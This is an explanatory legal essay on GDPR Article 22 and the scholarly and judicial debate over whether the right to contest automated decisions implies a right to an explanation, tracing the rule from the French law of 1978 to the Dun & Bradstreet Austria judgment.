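# The right to contest automated decisions under the GDPR, and whether it implies a duty to explain them

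## The GDPR's rules on automated decisions

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, is the main European law on the handling of personal data. It has applied to companies and public bodies in every member state since May 2018. Article 22 covers decisions that a computer makes about a person without meaningful human involvement, such as when a bank's website automatically turns down a loan application or recruitment software rejects a candidate before anyone has read the application. The person affected often has a right to contest the decision. The text is much less clear on whether the bank or employer must also explain it, and scholars, regulators and courts have argued over that since 2016.

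Under the GDPR, the data subject is the person whose personal data is processed, which here means the person the decision affects. The controller is the company or body that decides why and how to process the data, and it must fulfil the GDPR's duties. The supervisory authority is the national data protection regulator, which hears complaints, investigates and imposes fines.

### Article 22, paragraph by paragraph

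Under Article 22(1), a data subject has a right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing, including profiling", if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their ability to pay, their health or their performance at work. Article 22 covers profiling only if there is also a decision, and the SCHUFA case of 2023 concerned how early in a chain of events that "decision" occurs.

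Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In *Minding the machine*, Bygrave (2000) discussed the same word in the older EU law that Article 22 replaced. He noted that almost no decision would qualify on a very strict reading, because people write the programs. He took the word to cover any case in which nobody exercises real influence on the outcome. On his reading, a decision is still solely automated if a clerk signs off the computer's result without assessing it.

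PANELFIT's *Right not to be Subject to Automated Decision-Making*, guidance from a European research project, lists the termination of a contract, the denial of a social benefit and the refusal of citizenship or a residence permit as legal effects. "Similarly significant" effects are vaguer. In guidelines that PANELFIT summarises, the EU's data protection regulators look for a decision that could significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a lasting impact, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. The GDPR's own examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

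A decision that meets all these conditions is a solely automated decision under Article 22. Although paragraph 1 gives the data subject a "right", the EU Court of Justice has read it as a prohibition that binds the controller whether or not anyone objects.

Paragraph 2 then lifts the rule in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the data subject and the controller.
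- EU or national law authorises the decision, and that law "also lays down suitable measures" to safeguard the data subject's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests.
- The data subject has given explicit consent.

An online lender would normally look to the contract exception or to consent. A tax office would look to the exception for authorising laws.

Paragraph 3 contains the right to contest. A controller that relies on a contract or on consent must put suitable safeguards in place. The data subject must "at least" be able to obtain human intervention, which means having a person with real authority look at the decision, to express their point of view, and to contest the decision before the controller that took it. The paragraph sets no deadline for the controller's answer and no standard for the review, and it does not mention reasons. Much of the later argument depends on the words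 "at least", which leave room for further safeguards.

Paragraph 3 applies only "in the cases referred to in points (a) and (c)" of paragraph 2, the contract and consent exceptions. It does not cover decisions made under an authorising law. The legislature that passes such a law must include safeguards, but Article 22 does not prescribe which. *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) uses German tax law to show how much these can differ. That law keeps the workings of the tax authorities' risk-management systems secret, because taxpayers who understood how the software picks out suspicious cases could evade detection. Djeffal thinks independent oversight may protect people better than an explanation in some situations of this kind. Because paragraph 3 does not cover decisions under an authorising law, a person who wants to contest a public authority's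 decision may have to rely on national law for the right to do so.

Paragraph 4 restricts the use of sensitive data, which the GDPR calls special categories of data and which include data on health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and trade union membership. Even where one of the three exceptions applies, a controller may base a solely automated decision on such data only if the data subject has explicitly consented to their use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Suitable safeguards must be in place in both cases.

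### What controllers must tell people

Articles 13(2)(f), 14(2)(g) and 15(1)(h) of the GDPR use the same wording to require the controller to tell the data subject that solely automated decision-making exists and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and the envisaged consequences of the processing. The controller must provide this information unprompted under Articles 13 and 14, but only on request under Article 15.

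| Provision | Situation | Who acts first |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13(2)(f) | The controller collects the data from the data subject | The controller, when it collects the data |
| Article 14(2)(g) | The controller gets the data from somewhere else | The controller, within a month at the latest |
| Article 15(1)(h) | The data subject exercises the right of access | The data subject, by asking, at any time |

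Controllers usually meet their duties under Articles 13 and 14 with a privacy notice, a standard text for everyone. Under Article 15, by contrast, a particular person asks for the information, and may well do so after receiving a refusal. The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) judgment nonetheless treats the three provisions as a whole. Article 12(1) also requires the information to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, in clear and plain language.

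These duties attach to the decisions described in Article 22(1) and (4), and none of the three provisions mentions Article 22(3). The duties therefore also cover decisions authorised by law, so a benefits claimant may have a right to information about the system's logic while depending on national law for any right to contest the result. Because no cross-reference links the right to this information with the right to contest, a reader can connect them only by interpretation.

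The GDPR also allows limits on disclosure. Under Recital 63, access should not adversely affect trade secrets or software copyright, but protecting them should not result in a refusal to provide any information. Article 23 lets EU or national law restrict the information duties if this is necessary and proportionate.

A data subject who believes that a controller has broken any of these rules can complain to the supervisory authority, and can go to a national court if the authority's answer is unsatisfactory. They can also sue the controller directly. Under Article 80, a non-profit organisation active in data protection may in some circumstances act for them. A national court that is unsure what the GDPR means can refer the question to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, and a court of last instance generally must. The Court of Justice interprets the law, and the national court then decides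 the case.

Getting an explanation can take years. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract at 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the credit agency to explain the logic involved. The agency appealed, and a federal court found against it in October 2019, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. The woman went to a second court, which referred questions to the Court of Justice in February 2022 and received an answer three years later.

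### The explanation in recital 71

An EU regulation opens with a preamble of numbered recitals, which set out the legislators' reasons. The articles that follow create the rights and duties. A recital can help a court choose between two readings of an unclear article, but it has no legal force of its own. In a 1989 judgment about a different regulation, the Court of Justice said that a recital may cast light on a legal rule but "cannot in itself constitute such a rule". A supervisory authority therefore cannot fine a company for ignoring a recital unless the company has also breached an article.

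Recital 71, which accompanies Article 22, lists safeguards much like those in Article 22(3): human intervention, a chance to express one's point of view, and a chance to challenge the decision. It also says that the data subject should have the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment", which Article 22 does not mention. No other part of the GDPR expressly mentions an explanation of an automated decision.

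The GDPR's binding text includes a right to contest automated decisions, but the right to an explanation appears only in the preamble. One can argue that the legislators left explanation out of Article 22 because they did not want to require it. One can also argue that a right to contest is of little use to people who don't know why a decision went against them, so the binding text already implies a right to an explanation, either through the word "contest" or through the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved".

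Much depends on the kind of explanation at issue. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) distinguished two kinds in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. A system-level explanation describes how a decision system works in general, including the kinds of data it takes in, its criteria and categories, and its purpose. A decision-level explanation explains why the system reached its result about a particular person, including which of their data counted, how heavily, and which reference group they were compared with.

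They also distinguished explanations by timing, and illustrated the combinations with a credit score. Before scoring an applicant, a lender can describe the types of data it considers and warn that a low score may mean a higher interest rate. It cannot yet give reasons for the applicant's score, so an explanation given before the decision is a system-level one. A very simple model is a partial exception, since an applicant who has the full formula could work out the result in advance. After the scoring, the lender can still describe the system in general, but it can also tell the applicant their score, which features of their file went into it and with what weight. A decision-level explanation might also be counterfactual, stating what would have had to differ in the person's data for the result to differ. For a rejected borrower, this could be a single sentence about the income that would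 have been enough.

Under this scheme, recital 71 clearly describes a decision-level explanation given afterwards, because it concerns a decision already "reached". Articles 13 and 14 mostly apply before any decision, which suggests that they require system-level information. Article 15 is harder to classify. The data subject can invoke it after the decision, when reasons for the individual result are available, but its wording is identical to that of Articles 13 and 14, and a phrase such as "envisaged consequences" refers to the future. Wachter and colleagues concluded that Article 15 also yields only system-level information, but others read it more broadly.

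### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

The GDPR's rule on automated decisions comes from the French data protection law of 1978, which did not separate the right to know from the right to contest. That law followed a scandal over SAFARI, a government plan to link the state's files on citizens through a single identifier. According to Djeffal, the lawmakers were thinking more about future systems than existing ones. They had read about "crime coefficients" in the United States, and they feared that officials would use the computer to avoid responsibility.

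The definitive text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), dealt with automated decisions in two short articles. Article 2 barred administrative and private decisions that assess human behaviour solely on the basis of an automated profile, and barred courts from basing such judgments on a profile at all. Article 3 gave every person the right to know and to contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing whose results are invoked against them. It thus joined in one sentence the rights to know and to contest, which the GDPR would later separate.

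Few other countries copied the French rule until the EU began work on a common data protection law in 1990. The European Commission, as quoted by Bygrave, feared that institutions might decide about people on the basis of their "data shadow" alone and so deprive them of any influence on the outcome. Two years later it also worried that officials would defer to a machine's result because it seemed objective. The European Parliament proposed in 1992 to let people know and challenge the "information and arguments" used in automated processing that went against them. This proposal was nearly the same as the French Article 3, but it was dropped during the negotiations.

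The outcome was the European Union's *Directive 95/46/EC* (1995), which required member states to pass laws of their own, whereas a regulation such as the GDPR applies directly. Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that evaluated personal aspects such as creditworthiness or conduct, with exceptions for contracts and authorising laws. The only safeguard it named was an arrangement allowing the person "to put his point of view". The informational half of the French rule went into Article 12(a), which gave people a right to obtain, on request, "knowledge of the logic involved" in automated processing of their data. Recital 41 warned about trade secrets but, like recital 63 of the GDPR, added that this must not lead to all information being refused.

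Bygrave saw Article 12(a) as an important complement to Article 15. He reasoned that a controller must understand the logic before it can communicate it, and so must document at least which categories of data it uses and what role they play. He thought an objection required the controller to review its criteria critically, but not to change them. Wachter and colleagues surveyed two decades of practice under the directive and found few judgments on the "logic involved" and no consensus among member states about what it required. People could generally learn something about how a system worked, but little or nothing about their own case.

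The GDPR kept this division and strengthened both sides. Article 22(3) restored the right to contest a decision, alongside the right to human intervention. The GDPR also added explicit consent as an exception. Controllers now had to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" rather than just the "logic involved", and they had to do so without being asked, under Articles 13 and 14, as well as on request.

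The binding text nearly included a right to an explanation. The Commission's 2012 proposal had no such right, but in 2014 the Parliament voted for a version whose mandatory safeguards included a right to human assessment and to "an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, preferred to list the rights to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision in the article, and to move the explanation to a recital. The final text follows the Council. Recital 71 uses the Parliament's phrase almost unchanged but omits the earlier words "human assessment", so it is unclear what "such assessment" refers to. The Parliament's draft called for an explanation after a person had looked at the case, but the recital can just as easily mean an explanation of what the machine did, and both sides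 in the later dispute have generally read it that way.

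## The dispute of 2016 to 2018 over a right to explanation

The claim that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation became widely known through a short paper. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, both at Oxford, wrote *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* for a machine-learning workshop in the summer of 2016, a few months after the EU adopted the regulation. They said the law would "effectively create" a right to ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about oneself. They also warned that companies might have to overhaul standard techniques, and that a breach could cost up to 20 million euros or 4% of global revenue, whichever was greater.

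They focused more on what an explanation must contain than on where the law required one. They thought an adequate explanation must at least show how the inputs relate to the predictions, so that someone could tell which features matter most or whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan for a minority applicant. This relationship is easy to show for a linear model, which only adds up weighted inputs, but very hard to show for a neural network with many layers.

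A simulation in the same paper illustrates what can go unnoticed in an unexplained system. Every simulated borrower, white or non-white, had a 95% chance of repaying. The lender approved an applicant only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval for that chance was above 90%. In samples of 500 people, whenever fewer than 30% were non-white, the lender had too little data on non-white applicants to be that confident. It therefore rejected them all, although they were as likely to repay as the white applicants it approved.

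Goodman and Flaxman's legal argument took up only a few sentences and changed between versions of their paper. The first version quoted recital 71. In a later one, they relied instead on Articles 13 and 14, which require "meaningful information about the logic involved", and asked what it would take to explain an algorithm's decision. Their argument depends on the premise that information about the logic amounts to an explanation of the decision, which they assumed without arguing for it. When the paper appeared in a magazine in 2017, they said only that the law "may" create a right to explanation, where they had earlier written "will". By then, journalists, the British data protection regulator and a House of Commons committee had all written about such a right.

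### Article 22(3) and its recital

Wachter and colleagues, also at Oxford, posted their reply in January 2017. Their argument was narrower than the paper's title suggested. They accepted that controllers owe people some explanation in the form of system-level information, which they called a "right to be informed". But they argued that the GDPR contained no binding right to a decision-level explanation once a decision had been taken, whether in the safeguards of Article 22(3), the notification duties of Articles 13 and 14, or the right of access under Article 15.

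Wachter and colleagues began their argument about Article 22(3) by pointing out that its list of minimum safeguards does not include an explanation. Recital 71 could help establish a right to one only if the article were ambiguous, and they saw no ambiguity in the list. On their reading, a controller that provides the three listed safeguards has done what the paragraph currently requires.

This argument depends on the list of safeguards in Article 22(3) being complete until a court adds to it. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged this, and expected that a court might one day read "suitable measures" as including an explanation, perhaps because people can hardly contest a decision they do not understand. They therefore denied only that the law clearly required an explanation in 2017, and left open whether Article 22(3) could come to require one.

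Wachter and colleagues then argued from the drafting history that the legislators had deliberately made the right to an explanation non-binding. The negotiators had rejected the Parliament's stricter draft, which would also have covered decisions based "predominantly" on automated processing, and had left the right to an explanation in the recital.

Later in 2017, the legal scholars Selbst and Powles published the most detailed reply, *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*. They called this history inconclusive. The negotiators started from the 1995 directive and made many proposals that were not adopted, so a failure to agree on an addition need not mean that they agreed to exclude it. The negotiators may also have left the explanation out of Article 22(3) because Articles 12 to 15 already dealt with information.

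The first of these points is not very convincing, because the negotiators kept the Parliament's phrase in the recital rather than dropping it altogether, which looks deliberate. The second point is better. The Parliament's amendment concerned the safeguards in what became Article 22, so its defeat is good evidence about Article 22(3) but much weaker evidence about Articles 13 to 15. The Council's draft introduced the safeguards with "such as", whereas the final text has "at least", a small change that neither side discussed. It made the three named safeguards compulsory but left the list open.

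Wachter and colleagues also argued from the rule of law, citing the right to a fair trial. They thought it would be highly controversial to fine a controller before anyone had clearly defined its duty. Selbst and Powles did not answer this directly. It is a reasonable objection to a heavy fine for the first company that misjudges how much to disclose. It has less force when a court merely orders a company to hand over information, as usually happens in a dispute about access.

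A recital may strongly affect what an article means even if it cannot create a right. Kaminski (2019), writing mainly for American readers in *The Right to Explanation, Explained*, concluded that the GDPR does include a right to explanation. Her argument rests on the premise that the articles must be read together with the recitals and the regulators' guidelines, neither of which has the force of law. Casey (2018) argued that the guidelines matter in practice because regulators can investigate and fine companies, which therefore have to follow the regulators' reading of the right.

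On recitals, the two sides were closer than they appeared. Wachter and colleagues cited a 1997 judgment in which the Court of Justice said that anyone interpreting an EU act must take account of the reasons that led to its adoption. They and Kaminski could accept that rule and still disagree about whether the GDPR contains an ambiguity for recital 71 to resolve. The list of named safeguards may be clear, but "suitable measures" and "meaningful information" are both vague, and there seems little reason for a court to ignore the recital when interpreting them. Kaminski's reply answers the argument that recital 71 is irrelevant because it is not binding, but it does not show that the recital creates a duty on its own.

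At first, the guidelines were less help than this approach needs, because each side could quote the regulators against the other. In a draft of October 2017, which Selbst and Powles quoted, the regulators wrote that people can challenge a decision only if they "fully understand how it has been made and on what basis". But elsewhere in the draft they described Article 15 as "a more general form of oversight" and did not think it entitled people to the reasons for an individual result.

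Selbst and Powles also accused Wachter and colleagues of treating recitals inconsistently. Wachter and colleagues had set aside recital 71 because it is not binding, but had relied on recitals 47 and 63 to argue that trade secrets could severely limit what a controller must disclose. The criticism is largely fair, although they also mentioned Article 23, which is binding.

### What "meaningful information about the logic involved" requires

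The argument about Articles 13 to 15 matters more, because these articles are binding and expressly require controllers to provide information. Wachter and colleagues first pointed out that notice under Articles 13 and 14 generally comes before any decision, when the controller can only describe the system. They thought the month that Article 14 allows for giving notice made little difference. They also objected that Goodman and Flaxman had tied the notification duties to the safeguards in Article 22(3), although the GDPR makes no such link.

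Article 15 was harder for them, since a person can invoke it after the decision. They admitted that the wording alone could not settle the matter. Apart from the wording it shares with Articles 13 and 14 and the forward-looking phrase "envisaged consequences", they had three reasons for reading it narrowly:

- The German version speaks of the effects that the controller intends, which suggests a general account of what the system is for.
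- Recital 71 speaks of "an explanation of the decision reached". If the legislators had wanted the same thing in Article 15, it would be odd for them to use such different words.
- National authorities and courts had mostly read the similar right in the 1995 directive as a right to general information.

The national evidence was mixed, with the best support coming from Germany. The German data protection act gave people who had received an unfavourable automated decision a right to the main reasons for it and a separate right to know the "logical structure" of the processing. Having both rights would have been largely unnecessary if an account of the logic already included the reasons. In France, people could learn which types of data a system used but not, or not fully, how much weight each carried.

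In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice also allowed the credit agency SCHUFA to keep its scoring formula, weights and comparison groups secret. But the court did not decide how much of the "logic involved" an agency must disclose, because it held that a person had made the actual decision. The case shows how strongly German judges protected trade secrets, but it is only indirect evidence about automated decisions.

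Most decisions of Austria's data protection commission required only an account of how a system worked. In a 2007 decision, however, the commission said that the logic could include the criteria and their weights, subject to trade secrets. Wachter and colleagues took this as a sign that courts could read the phrase more broadly in future, though they thought it unlikely.

Selbst and Powles objected most strongly to how Wachter and colleagues read Article 15. Wachter and colleagues had inferred the meaning of "meaningful information about the logic involved" from the early timing of the notification duties in Articles 13 and 14, then applied that meaning to Article 15, which does not share that timing. The objection succeeds because the same words can call for different information at different times. A lender can explain its logic only in general terms before a decision, but when an applicant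 asks after a refusal, it also has the result and the data behind it.

Their own reading started from the word "meaningful", which was not in the directive and which they thought had to add something. On this reading, the information must be meaningful to the data subject, who usually has no technical training. It must also be useful, which they proposed to measure by what the person can do with it. At a minimum, it should enable people to exercise their rights under the GDPR and human rights law. For example, someone who suspects discrimination would need to understand the decision well enough to tell whether she had a case.

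They preferred this test to one based on dignity or autonomy, although they thought explanations serve those values too. It is hard to say how much explanation a person's autonomy requires, and such a vague interest tends to lose out to a company's definite interest in its trade secrets. They also did not want a fixed list of what an explanation must contain. A rule that a controller must always state the main factors behind a decision, for instance, might rule out a complex model that its owner could usefully explain in another way. They found support for a flexible approach in the French and Dutch versions of the GDPR, which refer to "useful" information, and in the German version, which uses a word meaning "informative" or "telling".

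Most of their case depends on this practical test. It has a basis in Article 12, which requires controllers to facilitate the exercise of data subjects' rights, but the GDPR does not state it explicitly. A sceptic could answer that people can also use general information, for example to decide whether to deal with a lender or to check whether it uses a kind of data that the law forbids. The test establishes a duty to explain individual decisions only if people need information about those decisions to exercise some of the rights it is supposed to serve, above all the right to contest.

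Selbst and Powles also criticised the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. A trained model is usually deterministic, so the same data always give the same result. Someone who has a complete account of the model and a person's data can therefore work out the decision about that person. Suppose a lender awards one point for every 500 euros of monthly income, takes away three for each missed payment in the past two years, and refuses anyone with fewer than four points. An applicant who earns 2,500 euros and has missed one payment has two points. If she knows the rule, she can work out before she applies that she will be refused. She can also see that the missed payment is the reason, because she would have five points without it.

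The same example shows the limit of this argument. The lender could truthfully tell the applicant that it considers income and payment history, which would describe the system without explaining why she was refused. Neither side thought the GDPR required a complete account of the model. An incomplete account can easily be too general to explain a particular decision, so determinism alone does not make the two kinds of explanation inseparable.

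Selbst and Powles answered this by returning to their test. A bare list of inputs might let an applicant check for errors, but it would explain little. They said the same of averages. A lender's report of which inputs matter most across all its customers might explain the result to a typical applicant but not to an unusual one. Each data subject holds the right individually, so the unusual applicant is also entitled to information she can use. If one accepts this practical test, the distinction between system and decision still describes what a company might disclose, but it no longer determines the minimum the company must disclose.

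An expert with all the weights of a large neural network could reproduce a result and still be unable to give an ordinary person a reason for it. Selbst and Powles acknowledged that many machine-learning systems were hard to explain at either level. In their view, if the law requires something that a technology cannot provide, the controller has to change the technology or stop using it.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice accepted that information provided under Article 15 must enable people to use their rights under Article 22(3), and rejected the view that Article 15 requires only a general description of the system. Scholars still debate the issue, and *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design* (Loredan, 2026) describes explainability as a "fundamental – yet controversial" requirement of EU data protection law.

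Part of the disagreement in 2017 was about the term "right to explanation". Selbst and Powles pointed out that a "right to be informed" about how a system works is itself a right to a kind of explanation. They feared that the first company to face a lawsuit would cite the title of the article by Wachter and colleagues, whatever the article said in detail. In November 2017, Wachter and Mittelstadt, writing with Chris Russell, repeated in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to explanation. They also proposed a form of explanation that controllers could give anyway.

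### A right to legible decisions

*Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists* (Malgieri and Comandé, 2017), published in the same journal as Selbst and Powles's article, reached a similar conclusion through a different argument. It started from the problem that the people affected by complex algorithms cannot read them. Publishing source code makes a system transparent, but most people will not understand it, while a simple summary is easy to understand but may conceal how the system works. Malgieri and Comandé called the combination of transparency and comprehensibility "legibility", and argued that "meaningful information" requires both.

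They applied this to an algorithm's design, which they called its architecture, and to its implementation, meaning how the controller uses it. They recommended that controllers carry out a "legibility test" to check whether they could meet the duty. A bank would then have to consider what purpose the score serves and how far its staff rely on it, as well as the formula its software uses.

Malgieri and Comandé's argument depends on reading Articles 13 to 15 and Article 22 as parts of one system. This is a good answer to the complaint that the information duties do not mention Article 22(3), because lawyers regularly use one provision of an act to interpret another without a cross-reference, and all these provisions concern the same decisions. The idea of legibility is a weaker answer to Wachter and colleagues on whether an explanation must cover the individual decision, since a controller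 could write a legible description of the system in general. To show that it must, Malgieri and Comandé need their claim that the logic includes how the controller applies the algorithm in practice, which a sceptic would dispute.

Selbst and Powles also read Article 22 as covering decisions with only nominal human involvement. Wachter and colleagues had warned that, on a strict reading of "solely", even a token human role might take a decision outside the rules, in which case a right to explanation would seldom apply. Selbst and Powles said little about the issue, but noted that such a reading would make the provisions almost pointless. The regulators agreed in their draft guidelines that a token gesture would not count as human involvement.

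### Whether the right would help anyone

Edwards and Veale were less concerned with whether the right existed than with what people could achieve with it. In *Slave to the Algorithm* (2017), they argued that a right to an explanation was unlikely to be a complete remedy for the harms that had made algorithms controversial. The law was unclear about when the right would apply. The explanations that computer scientists could produce might also not be what lawyers meant by "meaningful information", since their usefulness depends on the kind of model, the number of inputs and the person asking.

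Edwards and Veale saw promise in explanations that focus on the part of a model around one person's data, and in methods that learn how a model behaves by testing it from outside, which might avoid revealing trade secrets. But they worried that better explanations could seem to give people a remedy without actually providing one, which they called a "transparency fallacy".

The premise behind this argument is that individual rights in privacy law have long placed an unreasonable burden on the average data subject, as Edwards and Veale (2018) observed in *Enslaving the Algorithm*. Someone who has been refused a loan or lost a job has to notice that software made the decision, know which article to cite, write to the company, judge whether the answer is adequate, and find the time and money to challenge the decision. The phone customer in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* spent years doing this.

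None of the arguments for the right fully meets this objection. The test that Selbst and Powles proposed would improve the answer a person receives, but she would still have to ask for it and act on it. Even a good answer might not reveal a problem that affects a whole group. In Goodman and Flaxman's simulation, a rejected applicant might learn that the lender was not confident enough about her, but she could not see from her own file that the lender had turned down every non-white applicant for the same reason. An auditor with access to all the decisions could find this quickly.

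The right can still be useful despite this objection. Some mistakes affect only one person, who is often best placed to spot them. For example, a person's record may include a debt that belongs to someone with the same name. A few determined complainants can also establish a company's obligations to everyone else. Edwards and Veale accepted that individual rights can be useful and objected mainly to relying on them too heavily.

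They also looked for better models in other laws. French administrative law, as amended in 2016, entitles people to ask a public body how an algorithm contributed to a decision about them, which data it used, and which parameters and weights it applied to their case. This is clearly an explanation of an individual decision, and the right applies even when the decision is only partly automated. However, it covers only public bodies, which have to give the explanation only on request.

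Edwards and Veale therefore put more hope in duties that apply before anyone complains. One is the data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of risks that the GDPR requires before a controller starts high-risk processing. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR*, Kaminski and Malgieri (2019) later tried to connect the two approaches by proposing that controllers use these assessments to prepare "multi-layered explanations" of their systems, so that much of the work would be done before the first person asked. However, the GDPR does not require controllers to publish the assessments, so controllers largely decide whether outsiders see them.

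## Whether a decision can be contested without reasons

Recital 71, which mentions an explanation, is not binding, but Article 22(3), which contains the right to contest, is. Several scholars have therefore tried to derive a duty to explain from the right to contest. They argue that contesting a decision means giving grounds against it, which a person can do only if she knows what the decision rests on. Usually only the controller knows that, so they conclude that the controller has to tell her. If this inference is sound, controllers have a duty to give reasons even though the legislators moved the explanation into the preamble.

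Each step in the argument from a right to contest to a duty to explain is open to doubt. Someone might contest a decision without giving any grounds, or might find grounds without knowing how the controller made the decision. And a person who badly needs information does not always have a legal right to get it from her opponent.

### What it means to contest

Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, argued that contesting a decision must mean more than asking for a person to look at the case or telling the controller that its decision was wrong. Article 22(3) lists human intervention and the expression of one's point of view as separate safeguards, and under that narrow reading the right to contest would add nothing to them.

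The right to object in Article 21 concerns the processing of data rather than the resulting decision. Someone who objects to direct marketing need not give a reason, and the company must stop. In the other cases that Article 21 covers, she has to point to something about her own situation, and the company may continue if it has strong enough reasons. A person who contests a decision under Article 22(3), by contrast, has consented to the automation or sought a contract that requires it, so her complaint has to be about the decision and not simply that a computer made it.

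To work out what the right to contest requires, Sarra used the Roman *litis contestatio*, the stage of a lawsuit at which the parties called witnesses and fixed the terms of the dispute. He concluded that a controller must let the person be heard and bring evidence, and must have someone impartial judge the dispute. He cited Mendoza and Bygrave's chapter *The Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* (2017) for the need for legal argument and a judgment. An employee who checks that the software ran properly and then confirms the result has intervened without judging the dispute. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) drew on the same chapter for the idea that contesting lets a person inspect whether a decision was lawful, fair and transparent. Mendoza and Bygrave thought Article 22 stronger on its face than the 1995 rule, but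 doubted that it would have much practical effect on profiling.

The comparison with the other safeguards is persuasive, because courts try not to read one item in a list as repeating another. The Roman history is less persuasive. As State and colleagues noted, recital 71 uses "challenge" where the article uses "contest", so the drafters probably did not have a Roman term of art in mind. It would also be hard for a bank to review its own refusal impartially.

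Article 21 also poses a difficulty for the first step of the inference, that contesting a decision requires grounds. It expressly requires grounds relating to the person's situation, but Article 22(3) doesn't require any, so a rejected applicant can start a contest by writing that she disagrees. The inference still works if she is merely allowed to give grounds, provided that the controller then has to deal with them. Without that duty, contesting a decision would be hard to distinguish from expressing a point of view.

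### A procedure with few rules

Kaminski and Urban's *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) examines how contesting a decision should work in practice and classifies systems for doing so along two lines. A system may set its details in advance, as a rule, or state a general standard and leave the details to whoever later interprets it. It may also focus on procedure or give people substantive rights. A procedural rule might require a lender to answer in writing within 30 days, and a substantive rule might require it to disregard any debt it cannot document. The corresponding standards would require only a fair process or a fair result.

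Combining the two distinctions produces four models, which Kaminski and Urban illustrated with the GDPR, American procedures for disputing credit card charges and online copyright claims, and the EU's "right to be forgotten". The GDPR's right to contest is comparatively vague. State and colleagues, following Kaminski and Urban's analysis, described it as a standard without specific procedural rules, which the regulators' guidelines have not supplied either.

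Kaminski and Urban valued challenges to decisions because they correct errors, change unjust outcomes, and make decisions more predictable and consistent. A company can correct an error without giving its reasons, but if it never explains its decisions, outsiders can't tell whether it treats similar people alike.

Because Article 22(3) is so vague, a controller could handle a contest in several ways. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* distinguishes four:

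- A person takes a new decision and ignores the algorithm.
- A person takes a new decision after considering the algorithm's assessment, the data subject's objections, or both.
- A person checks the data and the processing, and the algorithm then decides again.
- The algorithm decides again without any human involvement.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell thought an explanation could help with the last three, since it might expose wrong data, a poor inference or some other flaw. They argued that it would make no practical difference in the first case, because the person decides from scratch. But it seems an explanation could matter there too, because a loan officer who starts again will normally apply the same lending policy to the same file. An applicant who does not know that a missed payment counted against her may argue only about her income, and the officer may then refuse her again for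 the same reason.

Sarra worried that if someone contests a decision without also asking for human intervention, the controller might let software handle the contest, then the contest of that result, and so on. Only a request for human intervention would prevent this. But once a human reviewer has decided, the decision is no longer solely automated, so Article 22 no longer seems to apply and the right to contest may be lost. Sarra proposed that the right should be lost only if the reviewer changes the result, not if the reviewer merely confirms it.

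This would stop a company from ending every dispute by having an employee confirm the refusal. But the result is odd when the employee has considered the case properly and agrees with the software, because a person has then made the decision. It may be simpler to say that the right to contest applies to the original decision, which the software made alone, whoever reviews it later.

### What each kind of challenge requires

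How much a person needs to know depends on what she wants to argue. In the earlier example, a lender's points system turns an applicant down because she loses three points for one missed payment, the same number she would gain for 1,500 euros of monthly income. She could contest this in at least four ways.

| Kind of challenge | What she might argue | What she needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a new look | Someone should reconsider her application | That software refused her, and whom to ask |
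| Correcting the data | The missed payment was another customer's | Which data the lender used, and which of them counted against her |
| Disputing the rule | One missed payment should not cancel out 1,500 euros of income | The criteria, weights and cut-off, and the lender's reasons for them |
| Alleging illegality | The lender had no valid exception, misused health data or discriminated | The legal basis, the kinds of data, and sometimes the results for other applicants |

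She can ask the lender to review its decision without knowing the reasons for it, so the claim that nobody can contest a decision without an explanation is false. Such a request is also the easiest challenge for the lender to dismiss, because it gives the reviewer nothing specific to check.

She can ask for a copy of her data under Article 15 and have mistakes corrected under Article 16. If the lender holds only two entries on her, she will soon find the wrong one. But as Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell pointed out, controllers do not have to specify which records most influenced a decision, so a person may have to check tens of thousands of items. They proposed counterfactual explanations partly for this reason. If the lender tells her that it would have approved her without the missed payment, she knows which entry to check and that correcting it would change the result, even if she never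 sees the rest of the scoring rule.

Disputing the rule is more demanding. *On the possibility of normative contestation of automated data-driven decisions* (Bayamlıoğlu, 2018) describes two targets for such a challenge. A health insurer's software might infer from a customer's online search for deep-fryers that she eats deep-fried food, class her as a health risk and raise her premium. She can dispute the inference, since people may search for deep-fryers for other reasons, but to do so she needs to know which features the system used and how it constructed them. Or she can accept the inference and ask why that level of risk should lead to that premium, in which case she needs to know the rule that turns a score into a consequence and the reasons for it.

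Bayamlıoğlu also wanted people to know who else receives the decision, what else those recipients might use it for, and who is responsible for each part of it. A data broker, a software designer and the insurer may all have contributed to it, and a customer who writes to the wrong one will not succeed in contesting it.

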